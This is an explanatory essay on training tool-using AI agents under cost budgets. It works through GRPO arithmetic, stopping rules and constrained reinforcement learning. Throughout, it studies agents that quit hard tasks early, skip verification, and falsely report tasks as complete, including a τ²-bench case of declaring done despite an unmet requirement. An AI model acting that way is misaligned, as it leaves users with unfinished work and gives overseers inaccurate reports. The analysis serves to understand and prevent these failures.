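# Training Tool-Using AI Agents Under Budgets, and the Risk That They Stop Too Early

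## Agents, budgets and the decision to stop

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes text, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to run a command, search the web or edit a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing again. This continues until something ends the run, which is one complete attempt at a task. Each pass takes time and costs money, so developers increasingly train agents to do the same work with less. They do this with reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

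Training under a budget may also teach an agent to stop too early, because stopping uses less of the budget than anything else it can do next. An agent rewarded for using less of its budget can learn to avoid waste, but it can also learn to abandon hard tasks, skip the last check, or report unfinished work as done. Whether it does so depends on what ends the run, what the budget counts, and how the training turns a finished run into a reward.

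### A small repair job

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes one complete run. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. On its first turn, the agent runs the test suite, and three tests fail. On its second turn, it reads the source file and the test file. On its third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth turn is a single sentence saying that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. The loop ends because this turn doesn't request a tool.

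The loop stops without any check of the code. If the model had written the same sentence straight after the edit, without the second test run, the loop would have ended in the same way, one tool call sooner. Anthropic's software labels a run that ends normally "success" and uses other labels for runs that hit a limit or an error, so the shorter run would presumably get the same label as the longer one. A developer who wants more assurance can supply their own code to validate the result when the agent finishes.

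### What ends a run

GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents its Copilot command-line agent, states that the model determines when to stop and that the surrounding software is "purely mechanical". OpenAI's *Running agents* describes nearly the same loop, which raises an error if the run exceeds a set number of turns.

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) surveyed 17 agent frameworks, the software packages on which developers build agents, to find out how each framework's loop decides whether to continue and where the signal for that decision comes from. In 13 of them, the loop reads a signal generated by the model. In three, the framework's own code makes the decision. The paper leaves the remaining framework, CrewAI, unclassified. Its documentation gives a limit on iterations but no rule for normal completion.

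The most common signal among the 13 frameworks is a reply without a tool call, as in the repair job. It ends the loop in six of them, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In three others, including Hugging Face's smolagents, the loop ends when the model calls a special finishing tool, and in two it ends when the model's text contains an agreed phrase. The documentation for the remaining two does not make clear what form the signal takes.

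Many of these packages also count turns or iterations. Vercel's kit, for example, stops after 20 steps by default. Wang and colleagues treat such a counter as a backstop, because it limits the damage from a runaway loop but does not show whether the task is complete. They chose the frameworks for coverage and did not sample them, so the figure of 13 of 17 describes well-known software at one time and is not an estimate for agents in general. However, they also read the source code of five more packages that run inside deployed products, including the home-automation system Home Assistant and the coding agent OpenHands, and all five tested for a tool call in the same way.

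Letting the model decide when it has finished saves developers from writing new code to recognise completion for each kind of task. The model can signal completion on any task, but that signal is only as good as the model's judgement. The same authors found that almost every model they tested reported its progress reliably at some stages of a task and unreliably at others.

GitHub has one signal that fires whenever the loop ends and another that fires only if the model explicitly declares the task complete, which it may never do in ordinary chat. In the unattended "autopilot" mode, if the loop ends without that declaration, the software automatically sends the model a message that it has not marked the task complete and should carry on. This makes stopping a little harder, but the model still controls when it stops, because it writes the declaration itself.

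### Why developers want thrift, and what they count

Agents can waste a lot of money. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), an Anthropic tutorial, describes a research agent that drifts into fetching another hundred pages, and a coding agent that retries a flaky test (one that passes and fails at random) until morning. The developer finds out from the invoice. The cost of a single run may look small, and the tutorial's example, a brief on the market for monitoring software, cost $1.83. But such costs add up when a company runs agents all day with nobody watching.

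Delay matters as well as fees. Anthropic offers developers an "effort" setting that reduces both by having the model reason less within each response, and recommends the low setting for simple jobs such as listing files. A redundant search early in a run adds its own fee and also makes every later step somewhat more expensive, because its result stays in the conversation and the model rereads the whole conversation on each turn. Caching repeated text reduces this added expense.

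A budget can limit tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers usually bill by. It can also limit tool calls, steps (passes through the loop), compute (the amount of calculation), money or elapsed time. Reducing one of these does not necessarily reduce the others. The repair of auth.ts takes five tool calls over three tool-using turns, if each file read counts as one call. Reading one large file is a single call but may add thousands of tokens. An agent can respond to a limit on calls by thinking at greater length, or to a limit on tokens by making many short calls.

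### Cutoffs and budgets that the agent can see

The simplest way to impose a budget is a cutoff, where software ends the run when the budget runs out, whatever the agent is doing. Anthropic's kit lets developers limit the number of tool-using turns or the dollars spent, but neither limit is on by default. With a limit of two turns, the repair run would have ended after the agent had read both files but just before it made the edit.

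Avilla gave the market-research agent a cap of ten cents to demonstrate a cutoff. The session paused at $0.12 after 11 tool calls, before the agent had written anything to the user. It went two cents over because the software checks the total between requests and lets the request that crosses the cap finish. Avilla then raised the cap to $5.00, and the agent resumed where it had left off and completed the brief. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) describes a stricter method. Before each request, the controller sets aside the most that the response could cost, and it stops the run if the balance cannot cover that amount. Cutoffs are crude, but the record shows that a limit ended the run, so nobody need mistake the result for finished work.

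A developer can instead tell the agent its budget and let it pace itself. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a trial feature that shows the model a running countdown of the tokens left for the whole task, including its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and replies. The countdown is advisory, but a separate hard limit still applies to the length of each response. The feature is meant to let the agent summarise its findings as the budget runs low, rather than break off in the middle of an action.

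Anthropic warns that if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task of several hours, the model may decline the task, drastically reduce its scope, or stop early with a partial result. The company advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget and to start with a budget at the 99th percentile of that usage. An agent can therefore stop too soon just because it is shown a small budget, without any further training by the developer. In some of these cases, stopping early may even be sensible, because a partial report clearly labeled as partial can be more useful than a run that is cut off halfway through a change to a database.

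### A price in the reward

The remaining way acts earlier, during training. A cost penalty takes an amount off the reward for each unit of resource that a run uses, for instance

reward = success − price × number of tool calls,

where success is 1 or 0 and the price fixes how much reward one call costs. A cutoff leaves the agent's habits alone if it applies only after training. A cost penalty changes the policy, the learned rule by which the agent picks its next action, and the changed policy then goes with the agent to every later task, including tasks where nobody is short of money.

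What such a penalty teaches depends on how the training uses the reward. A common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, first appeared in a paper called *DeepSeekMath*. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each run receives a reward at the end. GRPO then scores every run against its own group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

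R_i is the reward of run i, and A_i is its "advantage". Training makes actions more likely if they come from runs with a positive advantage and less likely if they come from runs with a negative one, and a clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *SmartSnap* (2025) applies GRPO in this form to whole agent runs, so every action in a run shares the credit or blame for how the run ended.

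Suppose the agent tries the auth.ts repair four times, with no cost penalty, and two runs succeed. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the successful runs have an advantage of +1 and the failed runs −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) notes that this loss of signal is greatest on very easy and very hard tasks.

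Now take 0.02 off the reward for each call, and suppose that all four runs repair the bug. Three follow the full routine of five calls. One skips the second test run and makes four. The rewards are 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92, which looks like a trifling difference, but GRPO divides by the spread, and the spread is tiny too. The three runs that checked their work score about −0.58 each. The run that did not check scores +1.73. A price a hundred times smaller would give practically the same scores, since the price multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction alike and cancels. (Some versions add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and with a small enough price that constant begins to matter.)

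The result is worse when all four runs fail. If three of them make five calls each and the fourth stops after one, the fourth gets the +1.73.

These groups are invented, and actual training mixes them with many others. In a group with both successes and failures, a difference of 1 in the success reward far outweighs a difference of a few hundredths in the penalty. If skipping the test sometimes leaves the file broken, some groups will be mixed, and training on them will discourage skipping it. The penalty has the most influence when all the runs in a group succeed or all fail, which happens mostly on easy and hard tasks. Without the penalty, the agent would learn little from those tasks under GRPO.

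### Stopping badly, and stopping well

Premature termination occurs when an agent ends a run with requirements unmet and useful work still possible, such as when it repairs two of three failing tests and stops although it could have repaired the third. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines this failure as stopping before the task is fully complete, with steps or parts of the solution missing. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes "Stopping Too Early" among 36 types of exception drawn from a review of 55 studies.

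A skipped verification step is harder to spot. If the agent edits auth.ts correctly but doesn't rerun the tests, the user is still satisfied, and a reward based only on the final file gives the run the same score as one that reran them, or a higher score if tool calls are penalized. Skipping the tests does harm when the edit is wrong and a second test run would have exposed the error.

False completion means reporting that a task is complete when it isn't. An agent that stops when two of three tests pass and reports that the third still fails has stopped early but told the truth. If it reports that all three pass, it has both stopped early and falsely claimed completion. Wang and colleagues describe an example from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The task required a mobile connection of at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the model called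 the tool that declares the job done, which ended the run. If an agent makes a correct edit, skips the tests and reports that they pass, the report is not a false completion because the task is complete, but the agent had no basis for saying that the tests pass.

Agents also stop too late. Bi and colleagues list "termination miss", in which an agent carries on after the task is complete, and "step loop", in which it repeats earlier steps without reason. Both can happen even when the program has a visible exit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), which searches agents' source code for endless loops, points out that an exit may not end the loop if continuing depends on what the model writes or what a tool returns. Anything that makes early stopping harder risks more of both errors.

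Some tasks cannot be done. Suppose the third test in auth.ts needs a password for an outside service, and the agent has no way to get one. The agent should then stop and say why. Read literally, Bi and colleagues' definition would count that stop as premature because the task is incomplete, hence the added condition that useful work was still possible. That condition is hard to test in software. A reward for passing tests is zero whether the agent quit to save its budget or because it could do nothing more, and the surrounding program often doesn't record the difference either. In OpenHands, Wang and colleagues report, a text reply without a tool call sets the run's status to "finished", although the program has another status, "stuck", for an agent that is unable to proceed. GitHub's automatic message doesn't distinguish the two cases either. It urges the model to resolve errors and complete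 the remaining steps, which is good advice for an agent that gave up too soon but would waste the budget of one that lacks the password.

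## Theory: what a price on each step does to stopping

When the reward is success minus price times calls, stopping comes down to comparing two numbers. Suppose an agent is partway through a run. It has paid for its earlier calls whatever it does next, so they drop out. If it stops now, it succeeds with probability p. If it makes k more calls and then stops, it succeeds with probability q and pays k times the price. Continuing earns more on average when

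q − p > price × k.

Suppose k more calls would raise the agent's probability of success from p to q. The agent should make them only if the expected gain, q − p, exceeds their total price. The break-even price per call is therefore (q − p) / k, and at any higher price the agent earns more by stopping. If the agent could stop at several later points, the break-even price is the highest of the ratios for those points.

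### Which work a rising price removes first

Three invented cases show how differently a single price can act on different work.

| Situation | Success if the agent stops now | Further calls | Success after those calls | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work, not yet checked | 0.90 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| Hard task, not yet started | 0.10 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Easy task, not yet started | 0.50 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.225 |

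As the price per call rises, the agent gives up checking first, then hard tasks, then easy ones. At 0.02 it does all three. At 0.03 it stops checking but still works through the hard task, because ten calls leave an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, against 0.10 for a guess. At 0.06 the ten calls would use up the whole 0.60, so the agent guesses at once on the hard task. It keeps doing easy tasks until the price passes 0.225.

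The loss is easy to miss in an average. Suppose an agent that has already given up checking faces 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones. If the price rises from 0.04 to 0.06, the agent makes over a third fewer calls, and its overall success falls only from 91.5% to 86.5%. But its success on the hard tasks falls from 60% to 10%. These premature stops are optimal under this reward, so better training would only make the agent more consistent about them.

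The break-even price for the hard task depends on when the gains arrive. If the first five calls added 0.40 and the last five only 0.10, an agent charged 0.05 per call would stop after five, with success at 0.50. If nothing improved until the tenth call, an agent that looked only one call ahead would quit at any positive price. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) concerns a control network that refines its reading of a situation before acting, rather than tool calls, but the arithmetic is the same. In a small example from the paper, each step costs 1, and the value of stopping is 0 after one step, 0 after two and 3 after three. Continuing to the third step is best, even though the second adds nothing by itself. The paper proves that looking one step ahead is enough if no step adds more than the one before it. Software repair often breaks that condition, since reading files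 fixes nothing until the agent makes the edit.

Raising the price per step never increases the optimal number of steps, whatever the pattern of gains, as Salla and Stepputtis also prove. This holds for an agent whose abilities stay fixed, but training at a different price can change what each step achieves.

A flat price on each step can also direct effort to where it helps, provided the price is low enough. In another of their examples, three situations out of four gain nothing from steps after the first, while in the remaining one each step, up to four, adds a quarter of the full value. At any price between 0 and 0.25, an ideal agent takes four steps in that situation and one step in each of the others. It averages 1.75 steps and gets the full value of 1. A schedule that ignores the situation gets 0.86 with the same average number of steps. Above 0.25, the agent takes only one step in every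 situation.

### What a check is worth

*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives a general model of search in which a computation is useful only to the extent that its result improves later final decisions. When an agent runs a test, the useful result is usually a repair, because the test itself doesn't improve the work.

Suppose the check in the table starts with one call that runs the tests, the tests catch every error, and one finished job in ten contains an error. A repair takes ten calls and works half the time. Checking then takes two calls on average, one for the tests and ten more in a tenth of runs, and raises the success rate by 0.05. At a price of 0.03 per call, the agent won't run the tests. But if it already had a failing result, it would start the repair, because ten calls for a gain of 0.50 are worthwhile at any price up to 0.05. Above 0.05, it wouldn't repair even a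 known error, so running the tests would be pointless.

A more reliable agent has less reason to check. If only one job in fifty contains an error, the same routine gains 0.01 for 1.2 calls, and the break-even price falls to about 0.008. A price low enough for a less reliable agent to keep checking may therefore cause a more reliable agent to stop.

These gains are all in success as the grader records it. If the grader cannot detect the errors that a check would find, the check doesn't change recorded success, and the agent does better to skip it at any positive price. Salla and Stepputtis similarly prove that in their network, stopping at the earliest point is the only optimal choice when extra steps don't change the value. If the grader detects some of the errors, the recorded gain is proportional to the share it detects. With a grader that detects one in five, the check in the table raises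 recorded success from 0.98 to 0.99, and the agent drops the check when the price per step is above 0.005, even though the user would still have gained the full 0.05.

### Older results on when to stop thinking

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the rule to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information. In 1968, James Matheson and I. J. Good independently applied the idea to computation, Good with chess in mind. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later based a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason, on it. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing that computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computation involved. The agent stops and acts when no computation has a positive value.

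Hay and colleagues study a program that can run simulations, at a fixed cost each, before it chooses an action. They score a policy by the expected value of the action it finally chooses, minus the cost per simulation times the expected number of simulations, which is the cost-penalised reward in another setting. They prove that the best policy's average number of simulations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one simulation. The same reasoning limits how much checking is worthwhile. For the finished work in the table, perfect knowledge could add at most 0.10 to success, so at a price of 0.025 an ideal agent would make no more than four calls on average. Individual runs can exceed this limit. In one of their examples, the best policy occasionally continues for an arbitrarily long time because the evidence keeps balancing out. A cutoff on every run would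 prevent this, so it is not equivalent to a price, even when both produce the same average cost.

They also show that a rule that looks only one step ahead never continues when the optimal policy would stop, but often stops when the optimal policy would continue. They explain that it often takes more than one computation to change one's mind about what to do.

*Learning to select computations*, like most of this literature, treats work as separate steps, but a continuous model gives a compact formula for when to stop. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) models the value of a solution after time t as 1 − e^(−rt), where r measures how fast the work progresses, and charges a constant cost c per unit of time. Maximizing value minus cost gives a stopping time of ln(r/c)/r and a solution value of 1 − c/r. If time is counted in calls and r is 0.2, a price of 0.05 stops the work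 after about seven calls, at a value of 0.75. Doubling the price stops it after about three and a half, at 0.50. A slower task with r = 0.05 gets no work at all even at a price of 0.05, so here too the same price reduces the value reached most on tasks where progress is slow.

These models describe an ideal agent that knows what further work would bring. Even a program with a full model of its situation usually cannot work out the best sequence of computations, a problem that *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) calls intractable. A language model learns when to stop by trial and error, which can introduce its own bias. Salla and Stepputtis derive whether training would raise or lower the probability of stopping at a given point. The answer depends on how stopping now compares with continuing as the agent currently does, which may be far from the best way to continue.

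Suppose an agent in training is still bad at the hard task, and ten calls bring it only to 0.30. The gain is 0.20, so the break-even price is 0.02. At a price of 0.03, training would push the agent to quit, although a skilled agent should carry on. The formula also includes the probability of reaching each stopping point, so an agent that seldom gets past the first call receives little correction about later steps and little practice at them. This suggests that the same price could do more damage early in training than late, but the formula cannot show how the agent's skill would develop because it treats the value of each stopping point as fixed. Some methods change the price during training.

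### How GRPO distorts the price

The break-even prices above assume that training responds to the reward in proportion. Under GRPO it does not, because of the division by the group's standard deviation. Consider four runs at the same task that all fail, after 10, 8, 6 and 2 calls. With a price of c, their rewards are −10c, −8c, −6c and −2c. The mean is −6.5c and the standard deviation about 2.96c, so the advantages are

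−1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52.

The price cancels, as in the auth.ts groups, so the quickest failure gets the same push at any positive price.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proved this cancellation for a small extra reward in groups where every run fails, and then tested its consequences. The extra reward paid agents for predicting what they would observe next, so the experiment does not directly test charges for calls. In simulated household tasks, agents trained with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on this reward all finished with success rates of 1% or less. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of an agent trained without the extra reward. For the cancellation to occur, the extra term must account for most of the spread in the group, and that spread must far exceed the constant in the denominator. Wang's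 software set the constant at one millionth, so almost any practical price would be large enough to meet the second condition.

Once an agent has begun to abandon a task, groups in which every run fails become common. If each run succeeds with probability 0.10, about 66% of groups of four contain no success. If the agent works properly and succeeds with probability 0.60, that share is below 3%. Quitting therefore produces more all-failure groups, and those groups reward quitting quickly.

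When every run in a group succeeds, as in the auth.ts repair, training penalizes the runs that checked their work. Suppose two of four runs check the finished work from the table and two don't. All four succeed in 73% of such groups, and the unchecked runs then score +1 and the checked runs −1. In the other groups, the checked runs usually score higher. Averaged over all groups, however, with a tiny price, that lead contributes only about 0.11, while the groups where every run succeeds contribute a deficit of 1.46. On balance, training discourages a check that is worth making under the stopping rule at any price up to 0.025.

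This calculation assumes that the runs are otherwise equally long. If their call counts also varied for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of five calls, the deficit would shrink to about 0.3, which is still larger than the lead.

If the division is dropped, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. A checked run's advantage then exceeds an unchecked run's by 0.05 − 2c on average, which is positive whenever c is below 0.025, and the stopping rule holds again. The four failures still rank in the same order, with advantages of −0.07, −0.03, 0.01 and 0.09 at a price of 0.02. The quickest failure is still reinforced, but weakly compared with runs in a group split evenly between success and failure, whose advantages are about ±0.5. Without the division, lowering the price weakens the incentive to quit.

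Developers already had another reason to remove the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, explains that dividing by a small standard deviation inflates advantages on tasks where nearly all runs have the same outcome. These tasks still don't dominate training when success is the only reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the size of GRPO's whole update for a group then equals the standard deviation of the rewards, which is zero when all runs have the same outcome and largest when they split evenly between success and failure. A penalty on each step removes this protection. By the same algebra, a group of four successes, two checked and two unchecked, gets as large an update as a group of two successes and two failures.

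Removing the division also weakens training. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), advantages shrink by a factor of about three in a group of eight with one success. A developer can compensate with larger training updates, which scale the effects of the success reward and the step price equally, so the break-even price doesn't change.

### Charging only the runs that succeed

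Another remedy is to penalize calls only when a run succeeds. In its simplest form, the reward becomes success × (1 − price × calls), so every failure scores zero, however many calls it made. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares such multiplicative penalties with the usual additive ones, for the length of single answers. It shows that under GRPO, an additive penalty contributes to the advantage with a fixed weight even when success gives no signal, while in a multiplicative penalty the task reward scales the influence of length. The paper's version divides the reward by 1 + α × (length / the group's average length), where α sets the strength of the penalty. This multiplies the reward by a factor between 0 and 1, so a long success never scores below a failure. With the simplest form, a long success can score below a failure. For example, at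 a price of 0.05, a success that took 25 calls would score −0.25.

In their training runs, additive penalties lowered the task reward at every weight they tried, while with the multiplicative penalty it kept rising. They also tried the scheme used for the Kimi k1.5 model, in which short failures earn no bonus but long failures are still penalized, and training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the additive form, though they did not isolate the cause. The arithmetic is consistent with their explanation. For the four failures above, the scheme gives advantages of about −1.51, −0.30, 0.90 and 0.90, so the two-call failure gets the same advantage as the six-call one and a much higher advantage than the other two.

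The multiplicative form allows a higher price before an agent gives up on a hard task, but not before it skips a check. An agent at the start of the hard task now compares 0.10 with 0.60 × (1 − 10c), so the break-even price rises from 0.05 to about 0.083. For a check after ten calls, the break-even price falls slightly, from 0.025 to 0.021, because those ten calls now also reduce the reward for each extra success.

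It also doesn't remove the problem with groups under GRPO. If all four runs fail, they all score zero and the agent learns nothing. This stops the reinforcement of quick failures, but it doesn't help an agent that already fails every time. *CIGPO* (2026) reports such a deadlock in a question-answering task, though there every run got the same minimum reward because of malformed outputs, not a price. The training signal fell to zero and the model could not recover. If all four runs succeed, the division again stretches the small cost differences to full size, and the shortest run scores highest.

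Li and colleagues drop groups in which every run earns the maximum reward. That would keep many checks from being penalized, but nearly unanimous groups remain a problem. They note that if 15 of 16 runs are correct, a correct run that is longer than average may still get a negative advantage.

Subtracting a penalty for each call only from successful runs weakens the push towards success, even when those runs all make the same number of calls. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) works out this effect for length penalties without the division. Failures still score zero, so the group's mean falls by less than the successes' scores do. Suppose two runs succeed after ten calls each, two fail, and the penalty is 0.02 per call. The successes score 0.80 and the group's mean is 0.40, so each success has an advantage of 0.40, which is still positive but smaller than the 0.50 it would have without the penalty.

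### When every tool loses to a guess

A penalty on each step can also make an agent stop using tools altogether. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for this in a proposition about cost-penalised GRPO. The agent in the paper answers questions about a live video, either immediately from the last four frames or after zooming in, recalling earlier footage or waiting for new frames, which incurs a penalty. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses η. The training method subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

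A tool that raises accuracy by some amount gains 1 + η times that amount in reward, because it turns a loss of η into a gain of 1. So if no tool raises accuracy by more than

price × cost of the cheapest tool / (1 + η),

every tool earns less on average than a direct answer. Let G be the gap between the average reward of direct answers and that of runs that use a tool, and let s be the share of runs that answer directly. The average advantages are then

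- for runs that use a tool: −s × G
- for direct answers: (1 − s) × G.

Training shifts runs from tool use to direct answers, and the pressure against each remaining tool run grows as tool runs become rarer. With a gap of 0.03, the average advantage of a tool run is −0.015 when half the runs answer directly and −0.027 when 90% do. A tool that is better than the others can keep a positive advantage for a while, because the others' poor results lower the group's mean. But its advantage also turns negative once direct answers are common enough.

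The condition is the same as the stopping rule, except that the gain in success is multiplied by 1 + η, so a penalty for wrong answers makes tools worth more. With η at 0.5, the check in the table would be worth making up to a price of 0.0375 instead of 0.025. The proposition also shows that removing the division is not enough to prevent collapse, because the advantages it uses are calculated without that division.

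In the paper's settings, the price is 0.03, η is 0.5, and costs run from 0 to 1. The threshold is therefore at most 0.02, or two percentage points of accuracy, which a useful tool should easily exceed. According to the paper, this low threshold still matters because blurry frames are often good enough to guess a multiple-choice answer, so the tools add almost nothing on many training questions. Suppose a full-cost tool raises accuracy by 30 points on one question in twenty and does nothing on the others. Its average gain is 1.5 points, which is below the threshold. An agent that cannot tell which questions benefit will learn to stop using the tool on all of them, while an agent that can tell could keep using it where it helps.

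The proposition gives the direction in which training pushes an agent with given accuracies, on average, at one moment. It doesn't prove that training ends with no tool calls, although tools did fall out of use in the paper's own runs. Its second part considers a natural fix, which is to add a bonus for useful evidence. If only recalling earlier footage earns the bonus, recall gains an advantage over zooming and waiting whenever the bonus outweighs the differences in accuracy and penalty, even on questions that need a closer look. The paper's training method instead gives a bonus for any of the three tools when the tool's evidence makes the correct answer more likely and the agent then answers correctly.

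## Theory: budgets and success floors as constraints

A developer who trains with a fixed penalty per tool call has to guess its size, and the right size differs from task to task. But the developer usually knows how many calls the company can allow per task, or how often the agent must succeed. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from such a requirement and finds the penalty during training.

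### Two directions

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. For a tool-using agent, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next message or tool call. The constrained version adds one or more costs, counted separately from the reward, and a limit on the expected total of each. The best policy earns the most reward while keeping to every limit.

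A developer can apply this to a budget in two directions:

- most success within a cost limit: maximise the success rate, subject to average calls ≤ b
- least cost above a success floor: minimise average calls, subject to success rate ≥ f.

*LACONIC* (2026) takes the first direction, limiting the length of a language model's answers. *PROTEUS* (Bhatti, Vaddina and Birru, 2026) takes the second, using a router that sends each question to one of several language models. The router tries to spend as little as possible while keeping average accuracy above a target that the operator sets.

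### From a floor to a price

Let C be the number of calls in a run, S its success (1 or 0), and f the floor. The usual method folds the constraint into the objective with a multiplier μ, which is never negative. The result is called the Lagrangian:

L = −E[C] + μ × (E[S] − f),

where E means the average over runs. For a fixed μ, the term μ × f is the same for every policy, so training can ignore it. The reward for one run is then μ × success − calls. Dividing by μ doesn't change which policy is best, and gives

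success − (1/μ) × calls.

This is the cost-penalised reward with a penalty of 1/μ per call. The multiplier μ is the number of calls that one success is worth, so a higher multiplier means a lower penalty. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same form for a system that either accepts one model's answer or calls a second model, with a limit on errors instead of a floor on success.

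A fixed price is therefore a multiplier that nobody updates, as Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out for a different kind of penalty. With a floor, the training software measures the success rate from time to time and adjusts the multiplier:

new μ = max(0, μ + step size × (f − measured success)).

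Suppose the floor is 0.80, the agent succeeds in 0.70 of its runs, the step size is 20 and μ is 10. The shortfall of 0.10 raises μ to 12, so the penalty per call falls from 0.10 to 0.083. If success later rises above 0.80, μ falls and the penalty rises again. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports this pattern in a language model trained under a limit on harmfulness, where the multiplier rose while harmfulness exceeded the limit and fell once harmfulness was within it.

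Lowering the penalty on resource use helps only if it changes the training updates. In groups where every run fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The multiplier can therefore keep rising while the agent keeps learning to quit, unless the developer removes the division.

Once the multiplier has settled, it is also a shadow price, which measures how much the objective worsens when a constraint is tightened slightly. Raising the floor by one percentage point adds about 0.01 × μ calls to the average task. If the constraint is instead a limit on calls, the multiplier is the penalty per call, and it equals the extra success that one more call would bring. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies this interpretation to an agent that searches a graph of facts under separate limits on steps, tokens and the size of the subgraph it builds. The multiplier on steps is the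 accuracy the agent would gain from one more step on average, so a developer can see which budget limits the agent most.

### Making the price less jumpy

The plain update has a lag. It adds up past shortfalls, so the multiplier remains high after the agent has recovered, until an equal surplus has worked it off. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify this as integral control, a method engineers know to be prone to overshooting and oscillation. They add the other two terms of a standard PID controller, a proportional term that responds to the current violation and a derivative term that responds when matters are getting worse. For a success floor, their rule becomes

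μ = integral term + K_P × (f − measured success) + K_D × (fall in success since the last measurement),

where K_P and K_D set the strength of the two new terms, the last term is zero if success has not fallen, and μ again cannot go below zero.

This example uses three successive measurements, with the same floor and starting multiplier as before. The last two columns add a proportional term with a strength of 50.

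| Measured success | Plain μ | Plain price | μ with proportional term | Price with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12.0 | 0.083 | 17.0 | 0.059 |
| 0.76 | 12.8 | 0.078 | 14.8 | 0.068 |
| 0.82 | 12.4 | 0.081 | 11.4 | 0.088 |

The proportional term makes calls much cheaper while the agent is failing, and withdraws most of the discount as soon as it recovers.

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. With the plain update, hazard costs oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. The proportional term damped the oscillations and kept the reward high, and the derivative term could prevent the overshoot. A much larger step size also removed the oscillations, but then the multiplier swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. They also found that the controller settings depend on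 the units. Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing every setting by ten, unless the software rescales the two training signals. A step size of 20 for a cost measured in calls would therefore be far too small for the same cost measured in tokens.

How fast the multiplier should change is unsettled. Stooke and colleagues note that the convergence proofs assume it changes more slowly than the policy, so training may go through many policies that break the constraint before the multiplier takes full effect. Bhatti and colleagues instead gave the multiplier a learning rate about a thousand times that of the policy. They settled on a step size of 0.4, with costs scaled between 0 and 1. Step sizes above 1.0 made the multiplier spike and destabilised training, while those below 0.1 made it slow to enforce the target.

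Their router met every accuracy target on two collections of benchmark questions, with targets from 0.85 to 0.91 on one and from 0.85 to 0.95 on the other. Their adaptation of an earlier router, which also uses a multiplier, met only 22% of its targets. But on the second collection, their router's accuracy was within five points of only 67% of the targets. Since it met every target, it must have overshot the rest by more than five points, adding cost for accuracy the operator had not requested. The result is encouraging, though the authors work for a company that builds such systems. A router also makes only one choice per question, so the result doesn't show that a floor will hold for an agent that makes dozens of choices in a run.

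### What the guarantee assumes

Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks. On each of 80 easy tasks, it makes three calls and succeeds with probability 0.95. On each of 20 hard tasks, its only options are to make 20 calls and succeed with probability 0.70, or to make one call and then guess, which succeeds with probability 0.05. If it makes 20 calls on every hard task, its expected success rate across all 100 tasks is 0.90, at an average of 6.4 calls per task. If it guesses on every hard task, the success rate falls to 0.77 and the average to 2.6 calls.

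With a success floor of 0.80, the policy that uses the fewest calls on average is a mixture. The agent works properly on a randomly chosen 23% of the hard tasks and guesses on the rest, averaging about 3.5 calls. If it had to treat all hard tasks alike, it would need the full 6.4.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that such a problem can be solved through its multiplier. Each value of μ gives a lower bound on the average number of calls needed to meet the floor. The duality gap is the difference between the highest of these bounds and the true minimum. In this example the highest bound comes at μ = 29.2, where full effort and abandonment both score −3.48 on the Lagrangian, giving a bound of 3.48 calls. The mixture uses exactly that many calls on average, so the gap is zero.

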